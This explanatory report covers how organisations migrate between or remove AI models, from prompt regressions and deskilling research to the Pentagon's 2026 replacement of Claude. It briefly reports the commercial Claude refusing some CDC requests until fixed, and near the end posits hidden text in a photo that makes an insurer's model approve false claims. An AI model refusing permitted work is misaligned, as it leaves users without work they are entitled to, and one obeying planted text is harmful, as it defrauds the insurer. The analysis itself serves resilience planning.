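A language model works from a prompt, which contains its instructions and the material they apply to. Two models can answer the same prompt differently, and a fixed correction cannot remove the difference because how they differ varies from case to case.

This can happen even when a customer moves to a newer version from the same supplier. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model. Each model graded, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answered a search query, and the researchers compared its grades with human ones. With one prompt, GPT-4o mini gave the same grade as the humans 55.8% of the time, while the later GPT-5 mini did so only 35.6% of the time. With a second prompt, which split the judgement into several questions, the same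 upgrade raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. A firm could not have predicted the effect of the upgrade without testing its own prompt.

A new model that is more accurate on average can also make mistakes that the old one didn't. Moving from one version of Gemini Flash Lite to the next raised exact matches from 46.8% to 54.1% on one set of queries, but the newer version wrongly graded 5.7% of the cases that the older one had got right. If the insurer's old model decides 9,000 claims correctly and its successor gets the same proportion of them wrong, 513 customers will get a wrong decision that they would not have got before.

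There is also no reliable way to identify those customers in advance. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested several warning signs, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, and found that the most useful one varied with the task and the update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that suppliers publish release notes but rarely disclose what a new version does worse.

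*As AI Models Age Out, Enterprises Pay the Price* (Eddy, 2026) cites an analyst at the research firm IDC who lists costs beyond reworking prompts, including updating connected systems, training staff and changing procedures based on the old model's behaviour. He also thinks AI makes software ten times harder to modernise, though this figure is an impression rather than a measurement.

### A migration from inventory to switch

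In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), Verint, which sells customer service software, describes in detail how it chose a replacement for Claude 3 Haiku. The model answered questions for call centre staff, using documents that the software had found. The service handled 5.3 million chats a month across six regions. Verint faces a migration like this about once a year for each model it uses, and every product built on that model has to move.

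**Inventory.** The first job is to list everything that relies on the old model. The insurer would list its prompts, the payment program that requires a fixed layout, and the tests it based on the old model's usual errors. It should also list any notes the model wrote for its own later use, such as summaries of long-running claims.

Those notes can be less useful when another model reads them. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had two small models write notes on 48 invented histories and then swapped the notes. One model's accuracy was 13.3 percentage points lower with the other's notes than with its own, while the other model's was 9.9 points higher. Swapping hardly changed accuracy when the models stored facts as records in a fixed format.

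Repairing the notes without the original history never restored accuracy to 90% of the new model's normal level. With the history, repair succeeded in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. So the insurer should keep the original claim files, even if its model uses only the summaries.

The inventory should include search indexes too. Many systems find relevant documents by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looking for similar lists. If a firm changes the model that produces the embeddings, it has to convert the whole index. In the same experiment, a full conversion improved accuracy by 11.9 points and a half-finished one by only 5.0. The half-converted system kept running without an error message.

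Next the firm needs a **test set**, which is a set of examples of the work with answers it trusts. Verint used 400 questions from two public collections and 51 questions of its own, and three people graded a sample of the answers by hand. The graders often disagreed about what counted as correct and had to agree on rules as they went. In one case, a grader misread the source and marked a wrong answer as correct.

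Verint then used another AI model to grade the rest, after measuring how often that grader was wrong. On the company's own questions, its best grader passed about 90.5% of correct answers but also 37.5% of incorrect ones. If correct and incorrect answers are equally common to begin with, the chance that a passed answer is really correct is:

0.905 / (0.905 + 0.375) = about 71%

An answer that the grader marked wrong still had about a 13% chance of being correct. Verint accounted for these errors when it compared models, so its estimates had wide margins. For example, it estimated that the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an openly released model, on Verint's own questions was 9.8 percentage points higher than Claude 3 Haiku's, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 16.2 points.

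Eleven models had passed Verint's checks on privacy, bias, cost and licensing. Verint dropped two because they could not reliably produce the layout its software needed, three because it could not be confident that they were at least as accurate as the old model, and one because it was too slow. Of the five that remained, only Qwen3-32B was available in every region, and it could not process files, so Verint replaced the old model with two.

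**Parallel running.** A test set contains only the cases that someone thought to include, so the firm should also run both models on live work for a while. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims a day. The clerks keep using the old model's drafts, and the insurer saves the new model's drafts for comparison. If the models disagree on 8% of claims, someone has to work out which was right in 80 cases a day. If an experienced assessor can review 20 cases a day, that takes four assessors. An insurer that no longer has experienced assessors can count the disagreements but cannot tell whether the new model is better.

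**Repair.** The team then corrects the prompts and surrounding software, and repeats the tests after each change. Some repairs are easy. Qwen3-32B had trouble with Verint's layout at first too, and adding a few examples to the prompt fixed it. But when Verint tried to improve its prompt for Nova 2 Lite, the other model it chose, neither rewriting by hand nor two automatic tools produced a clearly better prompt than the one it had written for Claude.

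In a regulated business, someone has to approve the new system. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of important cases and past failures, which the firm runs again whenever it changes the model. The tests check for new factual errors, leaks of private data, and requests that the old model refused but the new one accepts. They don't require the new answers to match the old ones word for word. The firm records the results and whether it accepted the change. Armed forces may have to recertify a whole system.

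**Switch.** Finally the firm moves its live work, perhaps a tenth of it at first, and keeps the old version ready in case of trouble. The firm can return to the old version only until the supplier shuts the old model down, which is a good reason to switch several weeks before the deadline.

Verint expected equal or better answers at lower cost, so a forced migration can leave a firm better off. But its evidence came from small tests in English, and the product serves customers in several languages.

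### How much performance a move costs

Controlled experiments give a better idea of how large the losses are. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts for GPT-4o on other models, first unchanged and then rewritten. The table shows the share of programming problems each model solved in HumanEval, a set of short exercises, and CodeContests, a set of harder competition problems.

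| New model and test | GPT-4o | New model, old prompt | New model, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, HumanEval | 91.1% | 68.7% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, CodeContests | 5.5% | 20.2% | 23.8% |
| o3, HumanEval | 91.1% | 92.3% | 97.2% |
| o3, CodeContests | 5.5% | 48.6% | 56.4% |

Rewriting the prompt helped in all four cases. On the short exercises, it raised Llama's score to about the best that the researchers reached with a prompt tuned for Llama itself. Llama still solved fewer exercises than GPT-4o had, because a prompt cannot make up for a weaker model. A firm that moves to a stronger model may gain even with its old prompt, as the o3 results show.

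An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools, such as a program that edits files. Besides a prompt, it depends on a harness, the software that supplies its tools and instructions. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) reports that a harness built for one model cut another model's success rate on a software security test by 12.2 percentage points.

Several studies, however, found that harnesses worked well when moved to other models. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a harness tuned on GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models tested, by 3.8 to 23.3 points. *HarnessCompass* (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.0% to 73.8% with a harness developed on GPT-5.4. In *Harness^2* (2026), a harness refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash improved three other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, though Claude gained less than three points.

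Evidence on whether prompts work as well when moved to another model is mixed. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) applied prompts tuned for one model to another in 49 pairings. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving prompts between models lowered accuracy on a test of reasoning about text by an average of 1.4%.

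These results conflict less than they seem, because the studies used different comparisons. Most of those that found gains compared a borrowed harness with a basic one, while *PromptBridge* compared a borrowed prompt with one rewritten for the new model. *Reinforcement Building* found both effects. A harness built for another model raised Gemma 4 31B's success rate by 24.5 points, but one built for Gemma raised it by 32.2. General advice, such as running the tests before finishing, probably helps most models, while some of the benefit comes from fitting the software to one model's habits.

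The insurer needs a third comparison, between the whole new system and the one it already has. A new model could do better with a borrowed harness than without it and still make more mistakes than the old model.

### Common interfaces and AI that does the migration

Firms can make it easier to change models later by keeping the model separate from the rest of their software. With a common interface, the insurer's payment program sends every request in one format, and a small piece of software translates it for whichever model is in use. A model-neutral platform offers many models through such an interface. Eddy reports that these designs make changing models faster and less risky.

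A common interface mostly solves the problem of connecting a model, but it doesn't make two models assess a claim the same way. The fixed-format records in Goyal and Ray's experiment worked well because they limited what the models could output, but fixed fields have no place for an unexpected fact about a claim.

AI can now do much of the remaining work. *PromptBridge*, for example, first found good prompts for the old and new models on a set of practice tasks. It then had GPT-5 describe how the two sets differed, and used the description to rewrite prompts for new tasks.

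In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea at Amazon on prompts that extract facts such as colour or screen size from product listings. Their software left the task description unchanged and searched for better wording of the parts that control layout and suit a particular model. It rejected any version that produced an unreadable answer.

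Each prompt received an F1 score, which is higher when a model finds more of the facts and makes up fewer. On Amazon's Nova Lite model, the old prompt scored 75.1%, the automatic translation 76.5% and an expert's version 76.6%. The stronger Nova Premier gained only half a point from translation, so this kind of repair may matter less as models improve.

The saving in labour was much larger. The researchers estimate that an expert needed about 60 working days per model, while the automatic method needed two days of human oversight. They give the same 60 days for all five models they list, so it is probably a rough estimate. The automatic work took one to six days from start to finish, not counting outside review or the launch.

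Savings on this scale could shorten the notice period a firm needs. In the earlier example, the insurer's move took 91 days, including six weeks spent changing software. If automation cut those six weeks to one, the move would take 56 days, just within Anthropic's 60-day notice period. Testing and parallel running would then take seven of the eight weeks.

Automatic repair can raise costs or lower accuracy. The translated prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised its F1 score by 0.6 points but more than tripled the cost of each request, from 5.1 to 16.2 cents. At 1,000 requests a day, that adds about $40,000 a year. One of the rival tools that Wang and colleagues tested lowered o3's score on the competition problems from 48.6% to 31.9%. A firm needs a good test set to catch such failures. Amazon had 128,000 labelled examples.

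### Whether people keep skills they stop using

Removing an AI system fully requires people who can do the work without AI. The best-known evidence that people may get worse at working without it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system.

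*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes this study and found no other direct evidence of lost skill. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before and the three months after the centres began using it. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the 1,443 examinations. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

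The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, and the patients examined without AI after the change may have differed from those examined without it before. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the result.

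A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The figures below show how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
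|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from its results before. The inexperienced doctors' figure stayed higher than before, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctors did the examinations. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

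The Norwegian trial has the better design for this question because it followed the same doctors through all three phases and removed the AI. But AI hardly changed the experienced doctors' results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures, though it covered only six doctors. Together, these studies suggest that lost skill is a real possibility in colonoscopy but not an established effect.

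People who never learn a skill may be a bigger problem. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) summarises an experiment in which students who practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than other students on an exam taken without it. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and their scores did not fall.

Programmers show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before. They gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant, then tested everyone without it. The AI group averaged 50% on the test and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The experiment measured what people learned in one short session, so it is weak evidence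 about whether experienced programmers forget what they already know.

For the insurer, this makes the newer clerks the main concern, because those who have only ever checked drafts have no earlier skill to recover. An assessor with twenty years of experience may be slow for only a few weeks after the model is removed.

### What happened when Italy lost ChatGPT

Researchers can use bans to study how suddenly losing AI affects output. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

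Their first analysis, of more than 8,000 users, found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that bypass internet blocks also rose in Italy, so part of the recovery may have come from people regaining access.

A second analysis in 2024, with more than 36,000 users, found that less experienced programmers produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the first analysis. The ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's release, before many firms had rebuilt their work around it, so it is poor evidence about an office that has used AI for years and let its experts go.

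### The enrichment paradox

Park and colleagues modelled the long-term effect mathematically. In their model, better AI can leave people less capable. They call this the "enrichment paradox", a name borrowed from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population.

The model follows two quantities. H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people delegate to AI:

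change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

change in D = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δ(1 − D)D²

In the first equation, people learn from the work they still do, at a rate α, and forget at a rate β as they delegate more. Learning is slow when skill is very low, because people build on what they already know. The small number ε, normally 0.01, allows people to relearn some skill even after losing all of it, for example through a training course. In the second equation, K is the AI's ability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, at a rate γ, and when others around them delegate, at a rate δ.

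Skill can therefore fall faster than it returns. The researchers fitted the first equation to school mathematics scores in 15 countries and got α = 0.013 and β = 0.004. With those values, someone with a skill level of 0.9 who delegates 90% of the work loses about 0.0031 per period. Someone whose skill has dropped to 0.1 and who stops using AI gains only about 0.0013 per period.

In simulations of 100 people with varying habits, skill stayed above 0.80 when the AI's ability was below 0.80. Skill fell to 0.59 when the AI's ability was 0.85, and to 0.16 when it was 0.90. The researchers then kept the AI's ability at 0.90 and made the simulated people do some of their work without AI.

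| Work done without AI | Average skill in the long run |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper's summary says that 20% practice preserves "92% more capability". This is correct but makes the gain sound larger than it is, because skill rises only from 0.159 to 0.305, less than a third of the maximum. Random AI failures had a similar effect because they forced people to practise. Skill rose from 0.127 with no failures to 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time.

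All of this depends on the assumptions, above all on how fast people learn compared with how fast they forget. If people always delegate the same share of their work, the first equation gives these long-run levels of skill:

| Share of work delegated | Learning 3.25 times as fast as forgetting (school scores) | Learning 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.15 |

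One day of practice a week would keep most of a skill in the right-hand column and almost none in the middle column. Nobody has measured this ratio for insurance clerks, and it probably varies widely between tasks.

The evidence for the rates is thin. For colonoscopy, the researchers set the rate of forgetting so that the model reproduced the drop in the Polish study. If they had used the Norwegian trial, the rate would have been close to zero. The school scores come from many countries and years, but the researchers used internet access as a measure of delegation, and much else changed in schools over those two decades.

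In the model, people also keep delegating more as long as the AI is better, and they learn nothing from checking its work. In practice, an insurer could limit delegation, and a clerk who has to explain why a draft is wrong probably does learn something. The researchers say the sharp threshold near 0.85 is a hypothesis until long-term studies test it.

Their claim that a society might need centuries to recover seems too strong. In their tests, raising ε, which represents help with relearning, from 0.01 to 0.25 cut recovery from 78 time units to 28. An office that keeps its training course, its manuals and a few people who can teach should therefore recover much sooner than one that has lost them all.

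Regular practice is sensible even if the model's numbers are wrong. The US aviation regulator recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low. Similarly, the insurer could send one claim in five to a clerk without an AI draft. If it receives 1,000 claims a day and each clerk handles 20, this would take ten clerks. Their decisions would also provide fresh examples for testing the next model, and the clerks would be able to judge disagreements during parallel running.

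Banks did not need such a programme for LIBOR because their loan officers never stopped judging borrowers. If the insurer's model disappeared when only five people could still assess a claim from scratch, they would get through 100 of the day's 1,000 claims, and the other 900 would wait no matter how good the insurer's contract and software were.

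## The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026

In 2026 the US Defense Department stopped using Claude, which its analysts relied on during a war with Iran, and moved their work to rival models. The department itself ordered the change after a dispute with Anthropic over what their contract should allow.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. The Pentagon replied that a supplier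 must not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of an important tool, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). It also argued that the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited, so the contract did not need to rule them out.

### Where Claude was in use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. At the height of the dispute, Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The Pentagon used it mainly to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns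 in them faster than an analyst could.

According to Mathews (2026), the Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir, a data analysis company. Palantir's Maven Smart System is a software platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. During the phase-out, Reuters reported in an article carried by Air Force Times that Maven contained many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software.

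In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to weapons. That should have made it easier to remove. But some developers had built agents to search large amounts of data, and they expected to lose those agents in the move.

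Defence contractors also used Claude. Some sold products containing Claude to the government, while others had only used it to write code. The second group's finished products might contain no AI, so it was unclear whether an order to remove Claude applied to them.

### Seven months from order to last use

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk the same day. This legal label is meant to keep out suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy on government systems, and the government had never used it against an American company. Hegseth's post, quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with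 Anthropic.

The formal determination is dated 3 March, but Anthropic (2026) told an appeals court that it did not receive the document until 19 March. By then the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had sent commanders a memo, dated 6 March, telling them to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The memo covered systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical activities with no workable alternative.

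| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declares the company a supply-chain risk |
| 3 March | Date of Hegseth's formal determination |
| 6 March | Davies orders removal within 180 days |
| 26 March | A federal court in California blocks one of two supply-chain designations |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington leaves the other in force |
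| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 10 September | A senior official says "about 90%" of the work has moved |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon |
| 5 October | The BBC reports the Pentagon's statement that it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

The Pentagon's 180-day deadline fell on 2 September, but some parts of the military set their own dates. The Air Force's research laboratory told contractors to finish by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

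The Pentagon as a whole was late to finish replacing Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude and puts it at about two months. That estimate seems too high, because the end of August to 5 October is about five weeks, and the Pentagon may have stopped using Claude a few days before the BBC reported it.

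### What people had expected in the spring

A person close to Palantir told *Scientific American* in March that changing the model itself was simple, but that reconnecting everything people had built around it and getting the new model through security reviews would be slow. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office took months.

Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported on 17 March that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, thought it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran. Joe Saunders, head of the security contractor RunSafe Security, gave the longest forecast, telling Reuters that certifying a new system in place of an existing one could take 12 to 18 months.

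| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| More than a month before the move could start (Stanley) | Rival models still in testing for classified systems in early June |
| Months to recertify systems (a contractor) | About seven months for the whole move |
| 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement (Saunders) | Pentagon reports that it finished in about seven |
| Removal within 180 days (Davies's order) | About a month late |

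The June entry comes from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), which reports that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

Saunders overestimated how long the whole project would take, but may have been right about particular systems. Maven had already been certified, and a new model inside an approved platform may need less review than a new platform. The Pentagon may also have shortened its reviews because its own leaders had set the deadline. If so, it saved some of the time by checking less, and the errors that a longer review would have caught would appear only later.

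Kahn worried about this kind of error. People who had used Claude for months had learned which of its answers needed checking. With a new model, they might keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's. She expected the risk to be highest early on and to mostly affect the heaviest users, who had built the most elaborate workflows.

The 90% figure came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of September.

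He did not say what the 90% was a share of, and a share of systems can differ greatly from a share of work. Suppose the Pentagon had 100 systems that used Claude, and five large ones did half of the work. If ten systems remained and all were small, about 5% of the work would still have depended on Claude. If the ten included the five large ones, the figure would have been about 53%. Michael's claim about Maven suggests a figure towards the low end, since Maven is the largest known user, but that claim is disputed.

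### Users who waited

Many people who used Claude did not want to give it up. Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters they thought it was better than the alternatives. One contractor complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the six months were up.

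Others complied without enthusiasm. One official told Reuters that nobody wanted to end their career over this. The official also said staff were now doing some of Claude's former work by hand, such as searching large datasets in programs like Excel. Contractors had to choose between committing fully to another supplier and leaving Claude in a way that would let them return quickly.

Waiting was not necessarily foolish, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a team needs ten weeks of work to move off Claude now, or 15 if it waits and then has to rush. If p is the chance that the government lifts the ban in time, then:

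cost of moving now = 10 weeks

expected cost of waiting = 15 × (1 − p) weeks

Waiting takes less work on average whenever p is above one in three. If missing the deadline also brings a penalty that the team considers as bad as another 15 weeks of work, the expected loss from waiting doubles, and p has to be above two in three. Banks had put off leaving LIBOR for a similar reason, until regulators made its end nearly certain. The Pentagon's leaders could easily raise the penalty, but they had less control over what people believed p was.

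Users had reason to think the ban might not last. Right after announcing it, the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic and told the company that the two sides were very close. In late August, the California court noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Michael had said publicly in early March that the talks were dead, but a user who knew about the other contacts could reasonably doubt him.

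### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the first designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that on 8 April three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second while they considered the case. The judges did agree that the case needed a quick decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

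Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August, days before the removal deadline. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond first. The government had at first relied on the claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery. By the time of the ruling, no one disputed that the company could not, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

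On 25 September, however, the Washington court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation was reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a model with too many constraints might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail.

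That worry had some basis, because in 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the military used Claude Gov, and the two disputed limits on its use existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. After the September ruling, Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full appeals court to review the case.

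Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI suppliers, so even a complete victory for Anthropic in the lawsuits would not have obliged the department to keep Claude. Staff who were counting on a reversal needed the Pentagon's leaders to change their minds, which a court could not order. Still, the March ruling probably encouraged some people to wait, because it made a settlement look more likely.

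Contractors had a harder problem because the government kept describing the ban differently. Hegseth's post covered all business with Anthropic, but Davies's memo covered only work on Pentagon contracts. Government lawyers described an even narrower ban in court, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a digest from the law firm Wiley. They said the designation before the California court would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software, even for a national security system. The Pentagon could still forbid this, but only by a separate instruction.

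Because the rules were unclear, firms that depended on military contracts followed the strictest interpretation. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reported that within about a week of the ban, ten start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. Microsoft, which had more lawyers and less at stake in any one contract, decided that it could keep working with Anthropic on everything outside defence. Legal uncertainty therefore slowed the replacement of Claude by some users inside the Pentagon but sped it up among small suppliers, for which a wrong guess was too risky.

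### Disagreement about how and when it ended

In September, Michael described the move as easy and nearly finished. He said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, claimed in a television interview on 11 October that the replacement was complete and had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

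However, several of the BBC's sources said Claude was still in use until the beginning of October, including for operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the BBC's report. A former defence official told the BBC that such tools were not "plug and play" and that removing them once they were built in would be painful.

These accounts may both be right, because Michael admitted on 10 September that about a tenth of the work had not moved, and the BBC's sources may have been describing that tenth. The published accounts do not establish whether the Iran work in late September still ran on Claude inside Maven. If it did, the two accounts contradict each other, because Michael had said that everything in Maven had moved long before. Rival models were still in testing in June, so "months ago" could hardly have meant earlier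 than the summer.

Everyone quoted had some reason to be biased. Michael had led the failed negotiations, and a painless replacement made the decision to break with Anthropic look better. Palantir sells software that lets customers choose between models, and Sankar said in the same interview that this choice was driving the company's commercial growth. On the other side, the BBC's sources and most of Reuters's were anonymous, and some of Reuters's had lost a tool they preferred. Anthropic also benefits if Claude looks hard to replace.

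Sankar's claim of no impact is the hardest to accept. Staff who went back to Excel for work Claude had done must have lost time, at least for a while. He may have meant that no military operation failed or was postponed, which is a much weaker claim that outsiders cannot check.

One official, who paid for Claude at home, told Vincent that it could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified AI work, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. Claude would probably have been slow there too, so the complaint is weak evidence that the replacements were worse.

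The cost is even less clear. Saunders called it "substantial" and also mentioned lost productivity, but neither Saunders, Michael nor Sankar gave a figure. A full count would have to include Palantir's rebuilding, the security reviews, the contractors' searches for Claude in their products, and months of slower work by analysts.

### Why seven months was enough

The Pentagon was a single customer with a chain of command, so its leaders could set one date, let only one official approve exemptions and discipline people who ignored the order. Companies were also competing for the work. OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks within hours of the ban, and by October the Pentagon was using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with openly released ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

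Claude also remained available during the transition, so staff could keep using it until a new model was ready. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a handover. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth's original order gave Anthropic six months to transfer its services to another provider. The Pentagon overran this deadline, even though 180 days is three times the minimum notice that Anthropic gives ordinary customers when it retires a model.

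Much of that time probably went on work that could have been done before the dispute. When LIBOR's last panel closed, SOFR had been in use for five years. In March 2026 the Pentagon had no second model running on its classified networks, so it had to test and approve replacements after ordering the removal. Michael called the reliance on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Lockheed Martin, which said it did not depend on any single AI supplier for any part of its work, expected "minimal impacts" from the same ban. That was the company's own forecast, but it fits the difference in how the two organisations had prepared.

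Other large customers were not leaving Claude at the same time, so the Pentagon did not have to compete with them for rival companies' engineers and computing capacity. If a whole economy had been ordered to replace Claude, the wait for both would have been much longer.

The Pentagon did not try to manage without AI, except for the tasks that went back to Excel. The labour required may explain why. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. With a 40-hour week, the old method took 4,000 hours of work. Even if he exaggerated the difference tenfold, returning that planning to people would have required 100 times as much labour, from staff the Pentagon may no longer have had.

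## Removing AI systems quickly or without a substitute

The Pentagon had about seven months to replace Claude, kept using it in the meantime, and had several suppliers competing for the work. LIBOR's users had years to switch and a tested successor. An organisation would have none of these advantages if its AI system had to stop within days, or if every model it could buy had the same fault.

### When a system must stop at once

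Suppose fraudsters discover that hidden text in a photograph makes the insurer's model approve false claims, and a regulator orders the model shut off immediately. The insurer would need 91 days to move to another model, but the order gives it no time to do so.

Switching the model off also solves only part of the problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to, because people and other software may already have acted on the component's output. If the insurer's model had been open to the trick for 60 days, it would have processed 60,000 claims, and someone would have to find the false ones while new claims kept arriving.

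The insurer can start testing a rival's model if the trick works on only one company's, but the contract with a second supplier is useless if the trick works on every language model on the market. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that systems that share underlying models, data or instructions can make the same errors together, and that safeguards can fail together for the same reason.

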